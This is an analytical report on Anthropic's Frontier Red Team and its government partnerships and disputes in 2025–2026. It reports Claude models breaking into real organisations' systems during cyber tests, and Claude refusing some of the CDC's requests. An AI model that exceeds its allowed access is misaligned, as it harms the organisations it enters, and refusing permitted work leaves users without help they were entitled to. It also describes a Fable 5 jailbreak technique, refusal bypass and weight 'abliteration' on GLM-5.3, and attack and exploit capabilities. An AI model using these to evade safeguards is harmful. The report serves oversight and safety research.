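Anthropic's recent release documents also give little indication of whether NNSA tested its models. In a summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of its latest models, Anthropic explained its choice of safeguards in terms of chemical and biological misuse and noted a separate threat model for autonomy. NNSA could have tested the model even though the summary doesn't mention it.

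The classifier is less exposed to disputes with Washington. It runs on Anthropic's systems, and the company already has the indicators, so Anthropic could keep monitoring conversations even if NNSA ended all contact. Updating the classifier would be harder, because Anthropic would need NNSA to revise the indicators as models improve and to confirm that new labels are correct.

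## Other government partners and the disputes of 2026

Government bodies other than the nuclear agency have also used or tested Claude. The American and British AI institutes have tested Anthropic's models before release, and in 2025 a US national laboratory used Claude to stage attacks on a simulated water plant. In 2026 Anthropic had two disputes with the US government, one over limits on the military's use of Claude and one over an export control order that took two new models offline. There is no sign that the government cited a Frontier Red Team finding in either dispute. Some technical cooperation continued through both, though the public evidence doesn't cover every partner.

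### Testing by the American and British institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have both tested Claude under voluntary agreements. CAISI is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. CAISI announced its agreement with Anthropic, and a similar one with OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

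In its earlier document on red teaming and evaluations, Anthropic said it had pushed for more NIST funding so that the agency could take a central role in testing AI. Anthropic's outside testers then included the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that checked whether a model could gather resources, copy itself and become hard to shut down.

In March 2025 Anthropic reported that both institutes had tested its models before release. It said their latest work, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had helped it understand the model's "national security-relevant capabilities", and that it had drawn on this work when it assigned the model AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). In that account, Anthropic didn't say which subjects the institutes had tested, how the model scored, or whether their results agreed with its own. The institutes' analysis was one input among several, including the biology trial that had worried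 the Frontier Red Team. Outsiders can't tell how much it counted, or whether it only confirmed what Anthropic already thought.

The institutes have no veto under a voluntary agreement, but they get access to a model before the public does, and Anthropic has the model checked by people it doesn't employ.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, announced that CAISI would also test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's AI plans, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI's agreements let it evaluate models before and after release. It is unclear how Anthropic's new terms differ from the old ones.

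### Who manages the relationship

Anthropic's International Policy team, not the Frontier Red Team, manages contacts with the institutes, according to the job posting *Technical Policy Lead, Government & Third-Party Safety Partnerships*, which was open until 5 January 2026. The person hired would be the main day-to-day contact for CAISI and UK AISI, and would connect the institutes and other outside evaluators with Anthropic's Policy, Frontier Red Team, Alignment, Safeguards and Legal teams.

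The job covers testing models before and after release, testing safeguards, and joint research on alignment. The person would help Legal negotiate the agreements and arrange the testers' technical access. Presumably a question about Claude's hacking ability would go to the red team, and one about getting around its filters would go to Safeguards.

The same person would "evaluate and prioritize inbound requests" from outside safety organizations, so a member of the policy staff has some say over which questions get an answer. Someone has to choose, since staff time is limited. Anthropic wanted the partnerships to support its policy objectives, which included preparing for ASL-4 and aligning safety standards across countries. A request that served neither aim might have to wait, though Anthropic also wanted the partnerships to inform its safety teams' decisions. The posting describes what Anthropic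 planned, and there is no public evidence that it turned down an important test.

Anthropic preferred candidates who had worked at CAISI, UK AISI or a similar organization. People have also moved in the other direction. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, led CAISI in 2026, but Axios reported that he was pushed out after four days. Chris Fall replaced him. People who have worked on both sides understand how the tests work, but the more of them there are, the harder it is to see the institutes as outsiders.

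Anthropic wrote the posting before the reorganization of March 2026. The International Policy team probably now reports to Sarah Heck. If so, the red team and its main liaison to the institutes have different bosses. This could still work, because the liaison already had to coordinate with teams outside policy.

### A simulated water plant

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an Energy Department lab, wanted to know whether Claude could help people defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes their experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025.

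The researchers were automating adversary emulation, in which defenders copy a known attacker or attack to find weak points in a network. After fixing them, defenders run the attack again to see whether the fixes worked. Doing this by hand takes experts a long time, so defenders can't do it often.

PNNL first built a scaffold, software that turned plain-English instructions into long sequences of attack steps. It included ready-made tools for acting on computer networks, much like the Incalmo tools in the red team's earlier work with Carnegie Mellon. The researchers then had Claude attack a detailed model of a water treatment plant. PNNL runs the model for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps protect such systems. PNNL estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks.

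In one run, a tool failed to get around User Account Control, a Windows feature that limits what a program can do without permission. Claude received a report of the failure and switched to another known method, which worked. Someone following a fixed script would have been stuck when the tool failed. This suggests that defenders can't assume an AI-run attack will stop when one step fails.

The time saving is PNNL's own estimate, and Anthropic reported no timed comparison with human experts. It also didn't say whether the three hours included building the scaffold. If they didn't, the saving on a single attack would be smaller, though a laboratory that repeats attacks after every fix would soon make up the time spent on the scaffold. The experiment doesn't show that Claude could have attacked a real plant by itself, because PNNL's experts chose the attacks and built the tools.

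Anthropic supplied Claude, and PNNL supplied the expertise and the plant. Anthropic said neither could have done the experiment alone. It needed the government's equipment for this experiment, whereas for the nuclear tests it needed people with access to secrets. PNNL's Loc Truong and Kristopher Willis led the project and shared the data. Anthropic published its account under the Frontier Red Team's name, but it is unclear what else the team did.

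### The dispute with the Department of War

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been a satisfied customer of Anthropic's. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how that changed, based on mostly undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

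Military users had a looser usage policy than the public. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

Chief executive Dario Amodei based part of his argument on Claude's training and testing, which he told Emil Michael, an under secretary of the department, had led Anthropic to think it wasn't safe for either use. In his emails to Michael, he said the company believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. On 15 January 2026 he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's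 knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This was the closest the dispute came to a red-team finding, but there is no public evidence that Amodei was using Graham's results.

His argument was partly technical, but Anthropic also believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and testing could not settle that question.

On 24 February Amodei and Heck met Secretary of War Pete Hegseth. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and he said nothing about Anthropic's models being unsafe. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

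Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The red team was still in the policy organization then.

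### What the government cited

Judge Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which Michael wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Michael objected to Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and to its ability to change the model's weights and guardrails. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood the exchange.

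None of these grounds is a test result. By August the government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivering it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining complaint was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

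The government also cited a dispute over refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no evidence that the CDC was unhappy with the result. She didn't say which safeguard had caused the refusals. It may have been Claude's ordinary training or the ASL-3 classifiers, which the red team's trials had helped to justify. If the classifiers were responsible, the government was complaining about an indirect effect of the team's work.

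Those refusals counted against Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Department of War had feared that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, lists Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency among the evidence that made this fear reasonable.

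### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Both cases began on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere with the product | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
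| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | The department may exclude Anthropic from its supply chain |

Judge Lin also ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. The same three judges had already given that reason in April, in their order declining to suspend the designation. The order is quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

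In the D.C. Circuit case, Anthropic said it had no "kill switch" for a model already in use. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) pointed out that on this reading, any contractor might be a risk merely because it can influence its product. The government could therefore cite a safeguard that Anthropic adds because of a red-team test as evidence that the company manipulates its product.

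Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument when they asked the full court to rehear the case. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that developers might stop adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. The ruling may turn out to be narrower in practice, because it concerned a customer's demand for a particular contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, would have avoided the problem by limiting the law to deceptive or subversive interference, so that it wouldn't cover a contractor that is open about its restrictions.

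Anthropic's warnings about AI have also been used against the company. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November 2026 a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court not to rehear the case, pointing to Anthropic's statements about the threats posed by frontier models. It is unclear whether these included the red team's publications. As long as the team publishes its findings, it will keep producing material that can be used this way, wherever it sits in the company.

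The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked for the rehearing on 13 October, and the government formally opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

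### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second dispute was much shorter. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that Commerce was concerned that users could circumvent the guardrails. The government's evidence isn't public, so the details come from Anthropic, which was trying to get the order lifted.

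According to Anthropic, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. If so, the technique added little to what an attacker could already do.

Anthropic cited red-teaming results in its own defense. In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and the company's internal teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic didn't name the internal teams, so it is unclear whether the Frontier Red Team took part.

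The test results and the directive are consistent. The testers had found no jailbreak that worked broadly, while the government apparently acted on one that worked in a narrow case. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It planned to make jailbreaks hard to find and to catch attackers through monitoring. The disagreement was about how much remaining risk should keep a model off the market, and more testing wouldn't have resolved it. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

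On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress" in the company's work with the government on the risks. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had agreed to steps to limit the misuse of Fable's cyber abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). GovConWire reported that Anthropic would use four criteria for jailbreaks: how much capability they add, how broad it is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. The company also opened a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks. An agreed scale like this might have helped in June, when the two sides had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was.

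### Whether the technical work continued

The best evidence that it continued concerns CAISI. In May 2026, more than two months after Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, a Commerce spokesperson told Axios that the partnership with Anthropic was "ongoing". Judge Lin had issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked parts of the government's action. It is unclear whether CAISI stopped its tests in the four weeks before the injunction.

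The government's work on Fable's safeguards shows that some testing took place afterwards. Anthropic didn't name the agency, but it was most likely CAISI. If so, the Commerce Department helped test the model and then ordered its suspension within weeks. The testing evidently didn't prevent the suspension, but Anthropic's technical work with officials seems to have helped end it.

British testers had no dispute with Anthropic, but the June directive covered them as foreign nationals. UK AISI had tested Fable's safeguards before launch and studied an earlier Mythos model. Its staff presumably couldn't use the two new models until the department lifted the controls, unless Anthropic had permission to give them separate access. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so any on the Frontier Red Team would have lost access to the models they were supposed to study.

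Even the Pentagon kept up some contact with Anthropic. Shortly after the designation, its officials were still pursuing a contract and told the company that the two sides were "very close". In August Judge Lin wrote that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas, and TechSpot reported that other federal agencies were still using Fable and Mythos. Judge Lin thought this showed that the government didn't really fear sabotage. The D.C. Circuit thought the continued work was too limited to undermine the designation. Neither court needed to decide whether the contacts included tests of dangerous capabilities, and there is no public information about that.

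PNNL ran its water plant simulation before the disputes began, and neither PNNL nor Anthropic is known to have announced a follow-up. The Energy Department's March 2026 review of its dealings with Anthropic could have affected PNNL as well as the nuclear tests.

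## What the team publishes and for whom

Most of the Frontier Red Team's published work is about cyber security, and people who defend software and networks are best placed to use it. Although the team was placed under policy, officials are the most likely users of only 4 of the 23 posts counted below. Officials also hear from the team in briefings and hearings, so the count understates what the team does for them.

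### Counting the posts

The team's blog, red.anthropic.com, has posts dating back to June 2025. Anthropic wrote that the blog covers what frontier models mean for national security, and hoped it would be useful to "policymakers, civil society, and other AI researchers". It took the format from the informal updates of two of its research teams, Alignment Science and Interpretability.

The blog's index is incomplete. A copy from mid-2026 has ten posts and lacks at least four others from the same period, including the ones on the nuclear classifier and Claude Mythos Preview. The team's page on Anthropic's main website gave a total of 38 articles in November 2026. The list below has the 23 posts whose subject and year are known. Two are older than the blog.

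Posts are sorted by subject and likely user. A post's subject is the ability or event it mainly describes. Its likely user is the group that gets most of the post's advice or, if the post gives none, the group that could act soonest on its main result. "Developers" means Anthropic and other AI companies. The GLM-5.3 post could be for defenders or officials, but it counts as a post for officials because Anthropic filed it under Policy as well as under the team's name.

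| Date | Post | Subject | Likely user |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Pilot study of biological weapons risk | Biology | Officials |
| March 2025 | Progress report on several kinds of test | Other | Officials |
| June 2025 | Claude runs an office shop | Autonomy | Public |
| June 2025 | Tools for attacking simulated networks | Cyber | Defenders |
| July 2025 | Cyber tests of the Claude 4 models | Cyber | Developers |
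| August 2025 | Claude in hacking competitions | Cyber | Defenders |
| August 2025 | Nuclear classifier | Nuclear | Developers |
| September 2025 | Reasons to take biological risk seriously | Biology | Developers |
| November 2025 | Robot dog experiment | Autonomy | Public |
| December 2025 | Office shop, second phase | Autonomy | Public |
| December 2025 | Attacks on smart contracts | Cyber | Defenders |
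| January 2026 | Simulated water plant | Cyber | Defenders |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber | Defenders |
| May 2026 | Benchmarks for writing exploits | Cyber | Developers |
| June 2026 | Study of 832 banned accounts | Cyber | Defenders |
| June 2026 | Exploits for flaws already made public | Cyber | Defenders |
| July 2026 | Break-ins during cyber tests | Cyber | Developers |
| September 2026 | Intelligence targeting and drones | Other | Officials |
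| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | Officials |
| By November 2026 | Scanner for open-source software | Cyber | Defenders |
| By November 2026 | Security proofs for open-source libraries | Cyber | Defenders |
| By November 2026 | Origins of a cryptographic standard | Other | Public |
| By November 2026 | Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation | Other | Developers |

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
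|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | | | | |
| Cyber | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Biology | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Likely user** | | | | |
| Developers | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Officials | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Defenders | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Public | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **All posts** | 1 | 10 | 12 | 23 |

Another reader could categorize several posts differently. For instance, the July 2026 disclosure that Claude had broken into real systems is partly about autonomy. Cyber's lead over biology is less likely to change. Even if none of the remaining 15 or so articles were about cyber, 11 of them would have to be about biology for the two to tie.

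### What thinned out and what grew

Cybersecurity was the subject of 4 of the team's 10 posts in 2025 and 9 of 12 in 2026. The team stopped posting about biology, nuclear matters and the office experiments with shops and robots. Anthropic was still recruiting for autonomy work in May 2026, so that research probably continued without producing a post of its own.

One explanation is that the models became much better at hacking. UK AISI, which has no stake in Anthropic's choice of subjects, reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both in April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. A team that looks for new dangers would write more about cyber after that.

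Secrecy explains the biology gap better. Anthropic still tests for biological risk, but it reports the work in company documents. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, has sections on a changed threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and on how much the company redacts. Cyber results are also safer to publish, because a software flaw is much less useful to attackers once the software's maker fixes it, while human biology can't be patched in the same way.

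The two explanations work together, and the count can't show how much each contributed. If cyber had grown but biology had stayed as open as it was in September 2025, the team would probably have published at least one biology post in 2026. A third possibility is that Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders Anthropic's strongest model, created a steady demand for cyber research.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

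On 7 April 2026 the team published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. According to a summary by Old Dominion University (2026), the model went beyond Claude Opus 4.6 in its ability to find software flaws and then build and run working attacks that used them, called exploits. The summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, mentions flaws in cryptography libraries, exploits for major web browsers, and attacks on programs whose source code isn't public. More than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

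Anthropic didn't put the model on general sale, but it published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't offering commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained the decision six weeks later in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. They were most worried that the model could turn flaws into small building blocks of an attack and then combine the blocks into a complete one, and they called this one of the main reasons for the limited release. They conceded that in April no public benchmark was hard enough to measure this ability. Anthropic had therefore based the restriction on the team's own experiments, in which the model searched for unknown flaws and tried to exploit them.

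The numbers came in May, from three benchmarks:

- ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 flaws, since patched, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview took full control of the V8 process for 21 of them. No other model did so in the standard setup.
- ExploitGym, an academic benchmark with contributions from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has 898 patched flaws. In two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of them and Opus 4.6 in 15. The testers had switched off some of the usual security defenses.
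- On the team's own benchmark for smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next model.

Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, but the benchmark's authors checked the results and transcripts, which is more outside checking than most of the team's biology results have had. The main limit is that the model received the patch for each flaw, which told it where to look. An attacker hunting for unknown flaws has no such help. UK AISI also tested Mythos Preview in April and found it better than its predecessors but unable to carry out reliable autonomous attacks on well-defended networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

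Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in response to the unpatched flaws, naming eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks (Anthropic, 2026). They must have known about the model before the public did. They make or protect much of the world's software, so they could fix what the model found. None is a government body, and it isn't clear which officials Anthropic consulted before the launch.

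Anthropic later reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. It added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries and, by the autumn, had set up three levels of access that security teams could apply for.

Officials did later use Anthropic's partner list in deciding whom to trust. When the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 in June, after the export control order, it cleared roughly 100 American organizations, most of them from Glasswing, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

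### The study of 832 banned accounts

The team's tests measure what a model could do for an attacker. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) examines what attackers actually tried, based on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study appeared under the Frontier Red Team's name, although the cases came from automated safeguards and Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which may have done most of the work.

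The researchers summarized what each account had done, then matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of attack methods that security staff use as a common vocabulary. They counted 13,873 actions and gave each account a risk score out of 100. An account could get up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help and through which interface, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm.

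Most attackers wanted help with preparation. The largest group, 560 accounts, used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network), but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the next six.

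The number of methods an attacker used was a poor indicator of danger. The typical account used 16. The group behind the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used 30 and had the maximum risk score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many methods. The group had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that let the model scan networks, steal passwords and keys, and move between systems with little supervision. A person still controlled the final download of the stolen data.

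The rise from 33 to 56 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic also released stronger models during the year, and the score includes how much the model can help, so the same request could score higher in early 2026 than in early 2025. The 832 accounts also aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose accounts whose records had enough detail to analyze.

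Claude itself graded the attackers' skill. As a check, the researchers removed the skill grade, and the ranking of accounts barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.96). This addresses the worry about the skill grade but not about the other components of the score.

More than one organization used this study. Anthropic updated its classifiers, began blocking some requests in real time on its most capable models, and sent requests that could serve either attack or defense through a program for verified defenders. Verizon published some of the results in its annual data breach report. Anthropic was discussing with MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the catalog, how to add attacks that an AI model directs.

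Policy readers got a slightly different account. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter version filed under both Policy and Frontier Red Team, reports the same rise in risk scores but omits the caveat about better detection. Its conclusion is more cautious than the full study's, though, calling the evidence "consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous.

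### GLM-5.3 and the end of the head start

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. It took about three months. In August, Zhipu AI, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run or change.

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. The gap is small enough to be chance. These figures count attempts, whereas the 21 out of 41 from May counts flaws that the model exploited at least once, so the two results aren't directly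 comparable.

Researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 by hand. In one session, the model found several flaws in a browser component and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a computer if the user opened a malicious page. A smaller version built a working exploit from two publicly known flaws. That took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices.

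The post is mostly about safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's refusals 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers also made an "abliterated" copy of GLM-5.3, altering its weights to weaken its refusals, and found that it still did most ordinary tasks as well as before. The comparison with Claude covers only the techniques they tried, so it doesn't contradict the reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June.

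Zhipu held back the weights for about two weeks to finish security checks and limited the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. One observer told them he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons. But once the weights are public, people can use the model without going through the company's verified access program, and the company can't monitor what they do with their own copies.

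Anthropic's main finding about capability had independent support. CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September, and Fasano and colleagues cited its conclusion that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Zhipu had made a similar case, reporting that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on one cyber benchmark and trailed it on another, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Ahmed's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026) was more skeptical, mentioning Anthropic's planned share sale and the amount of computing power the model needs. That requirement keeps the full model out of reach of many small-time attackers, though this is less reassuring given the cheap exploit from the smaller version.

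Limiting Mythos gave defenders a head start of a little under five months, in which they found thousands of flaws, though whether they fixed them in time is a separate question. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the debate should focus less on denying models to attackers and more on helping defenders adopt AI quickly, even if attackers sometimes get access to the best models too. SecureWorld had called the restriction a failure as early as June, citing the previous model, GLM-5.2. Critics had a better case by September, but the June verdict was premature, because UK AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 on others, four to seven months behind Anthropic.

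### Advice to governments

The post most clearly meant for officials is about a subject the team hadn't covered before. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (10 September 2026) reports tests of whether models could use photos and messages to locate people, and write software to guide attack drones.

Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometers when guessing where 6,000 outdoor photos were taken, without using tools. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street images, have a median error of 151 kilometers, although they see different pictures and can move around in them. In a simulator, Claude Opus 5 wrote drone software that hit a parked, brightly colored car on 80 percent of launches. The hit rate fell to 47 percent for a car moving at road speed, and no model could consistently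 hit a camouflaged car or one trying to escape.

These abilities are close to the two uses that Anthropic refused the Department of War. The failures only loosely fit Dario Amodei's claim that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, because the team tested whether models could write guidance software, while Amodei was talking about Claude operating a weapon itself.

The team advised policymakers to look for ways to make society more resilient to these abilities, and advised democracies to update their surveillance laws. It also recommended protecting democracies' advantage in chips and chipmaking equipment. The researchers kept recommending policies after the split in March, even though export controls are the responsibility of Sarah Heck's Public Policy team.

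Logan Graham has also made the case in person, testifying before a House committee on 17 December 2025, about a month after Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign. The CV he filed for the hearing lists briefing "allied governments and top global media" among his duties and describes him as responsible for "evaluating and enhancing" what advanced models can do. "Enhancing" may only mean getting the best performance out of a model in a test, but it is an unusual word for the head of a red team to use in a filing to Congress.

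Graham also drew on the team's cyber work in his appeal for industry-wide standards and testing, which Revell reported on 23 July 2026. He said models could now hack devices and steal money, and that this had led to Project Glasswing. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic was about to disclose break-ins of its own.

### What the team holds back

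The team doesn't appear to have published a general rule for what is too sensitive to release. Graham has said only that his staff needed time to work this out. In practice, how they handle sensitive material varies by subject.

The team seems to usually decide whether to publish the details of a cyber attack by whether the software's maker has fixed the flaw. ExploitBench and ExploitGym use patched flaws, and the team released the data and software for its smart contract benchmark, whose attacks had already happened. In April, over 99 percent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have given attackers a list of targets. The team's page has a dashboard for coordinated disclosure, the practice of privately telling a software maker about a flaw so it can prepare a fix before the public hears.

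A patch doesn't remove the danger straight away, because many people are slow to install it. The team made this point in June, when it studied how much models speed up attacks on flaws that are public but still unfixed on some devices. Waiting for a patch therefore protects people who update promptly much better than those who don't.

When research involves people, the concern is privacy. Guru and colleagues removed identifying details from the banned accounts. In the targeting tests, the team used invented social media profiles for one experiment and an old, anonymized set of tweets for another, and blocked the models from searching the web for a user's exact words. Anthropic thought models would locate people more accurately without these limits, but wanted to be "cautious about if and how to further probe" this. In this area, the team may be forgoing experiments as well as withholding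 results.

Information about biology and nuclear weapons has no date after which it becomes safe to publish. The government decides what Anthropic may know about nuclear tests, and Anthropic decides how much to say about biology. Outsiders can eventually check many of the cyber results, but the biology results may stay secret indefinitely.

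## Whether the placement biases the findings

There is no public evidence that the Frontier Red Team has changed a result to suit Anthropic's policy staff or its sales. Outsiders who have tested the same models have mostly agreed with the team about what the models can do. Anthropic has a worse record when it describes its own failures. In the summer of 2026, after Claude models broke into real organizations' systems, the company blamed a faulty test setup and repeated this explanation to Congress. Within weeks it published evidence that the models' behavior was also at fault. The team had left the policy organization by then, so the episode is limited evidence about the effects of the old placement.

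### The accusation

The placement could bias the findings even if nobody invents a result. Researchers who share a boss with policy staff may choose topics that interest lawmakers, describe an ambiguous result in the way that is more useful for policy work, or leave a dull result unpublished. Nobody has to order this, because managers tend to hire and promote people whose work they find useful.

Whether the placement biases the findings is hard to test because Anthropic can benefit from either alarming or reassuring results. Alarming findings support its case for regulation and advertise the power of its models, while reassuring ones protect its sales and the share offering it filed for in October 2026. Someone who suspects both motives can explain any finding as bias, so a testable accusation has to specify the direction of the bias. The most plausible version is that Anthropic overstates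 the dangers of AI in general and of competitors' models, and understates its own failures.

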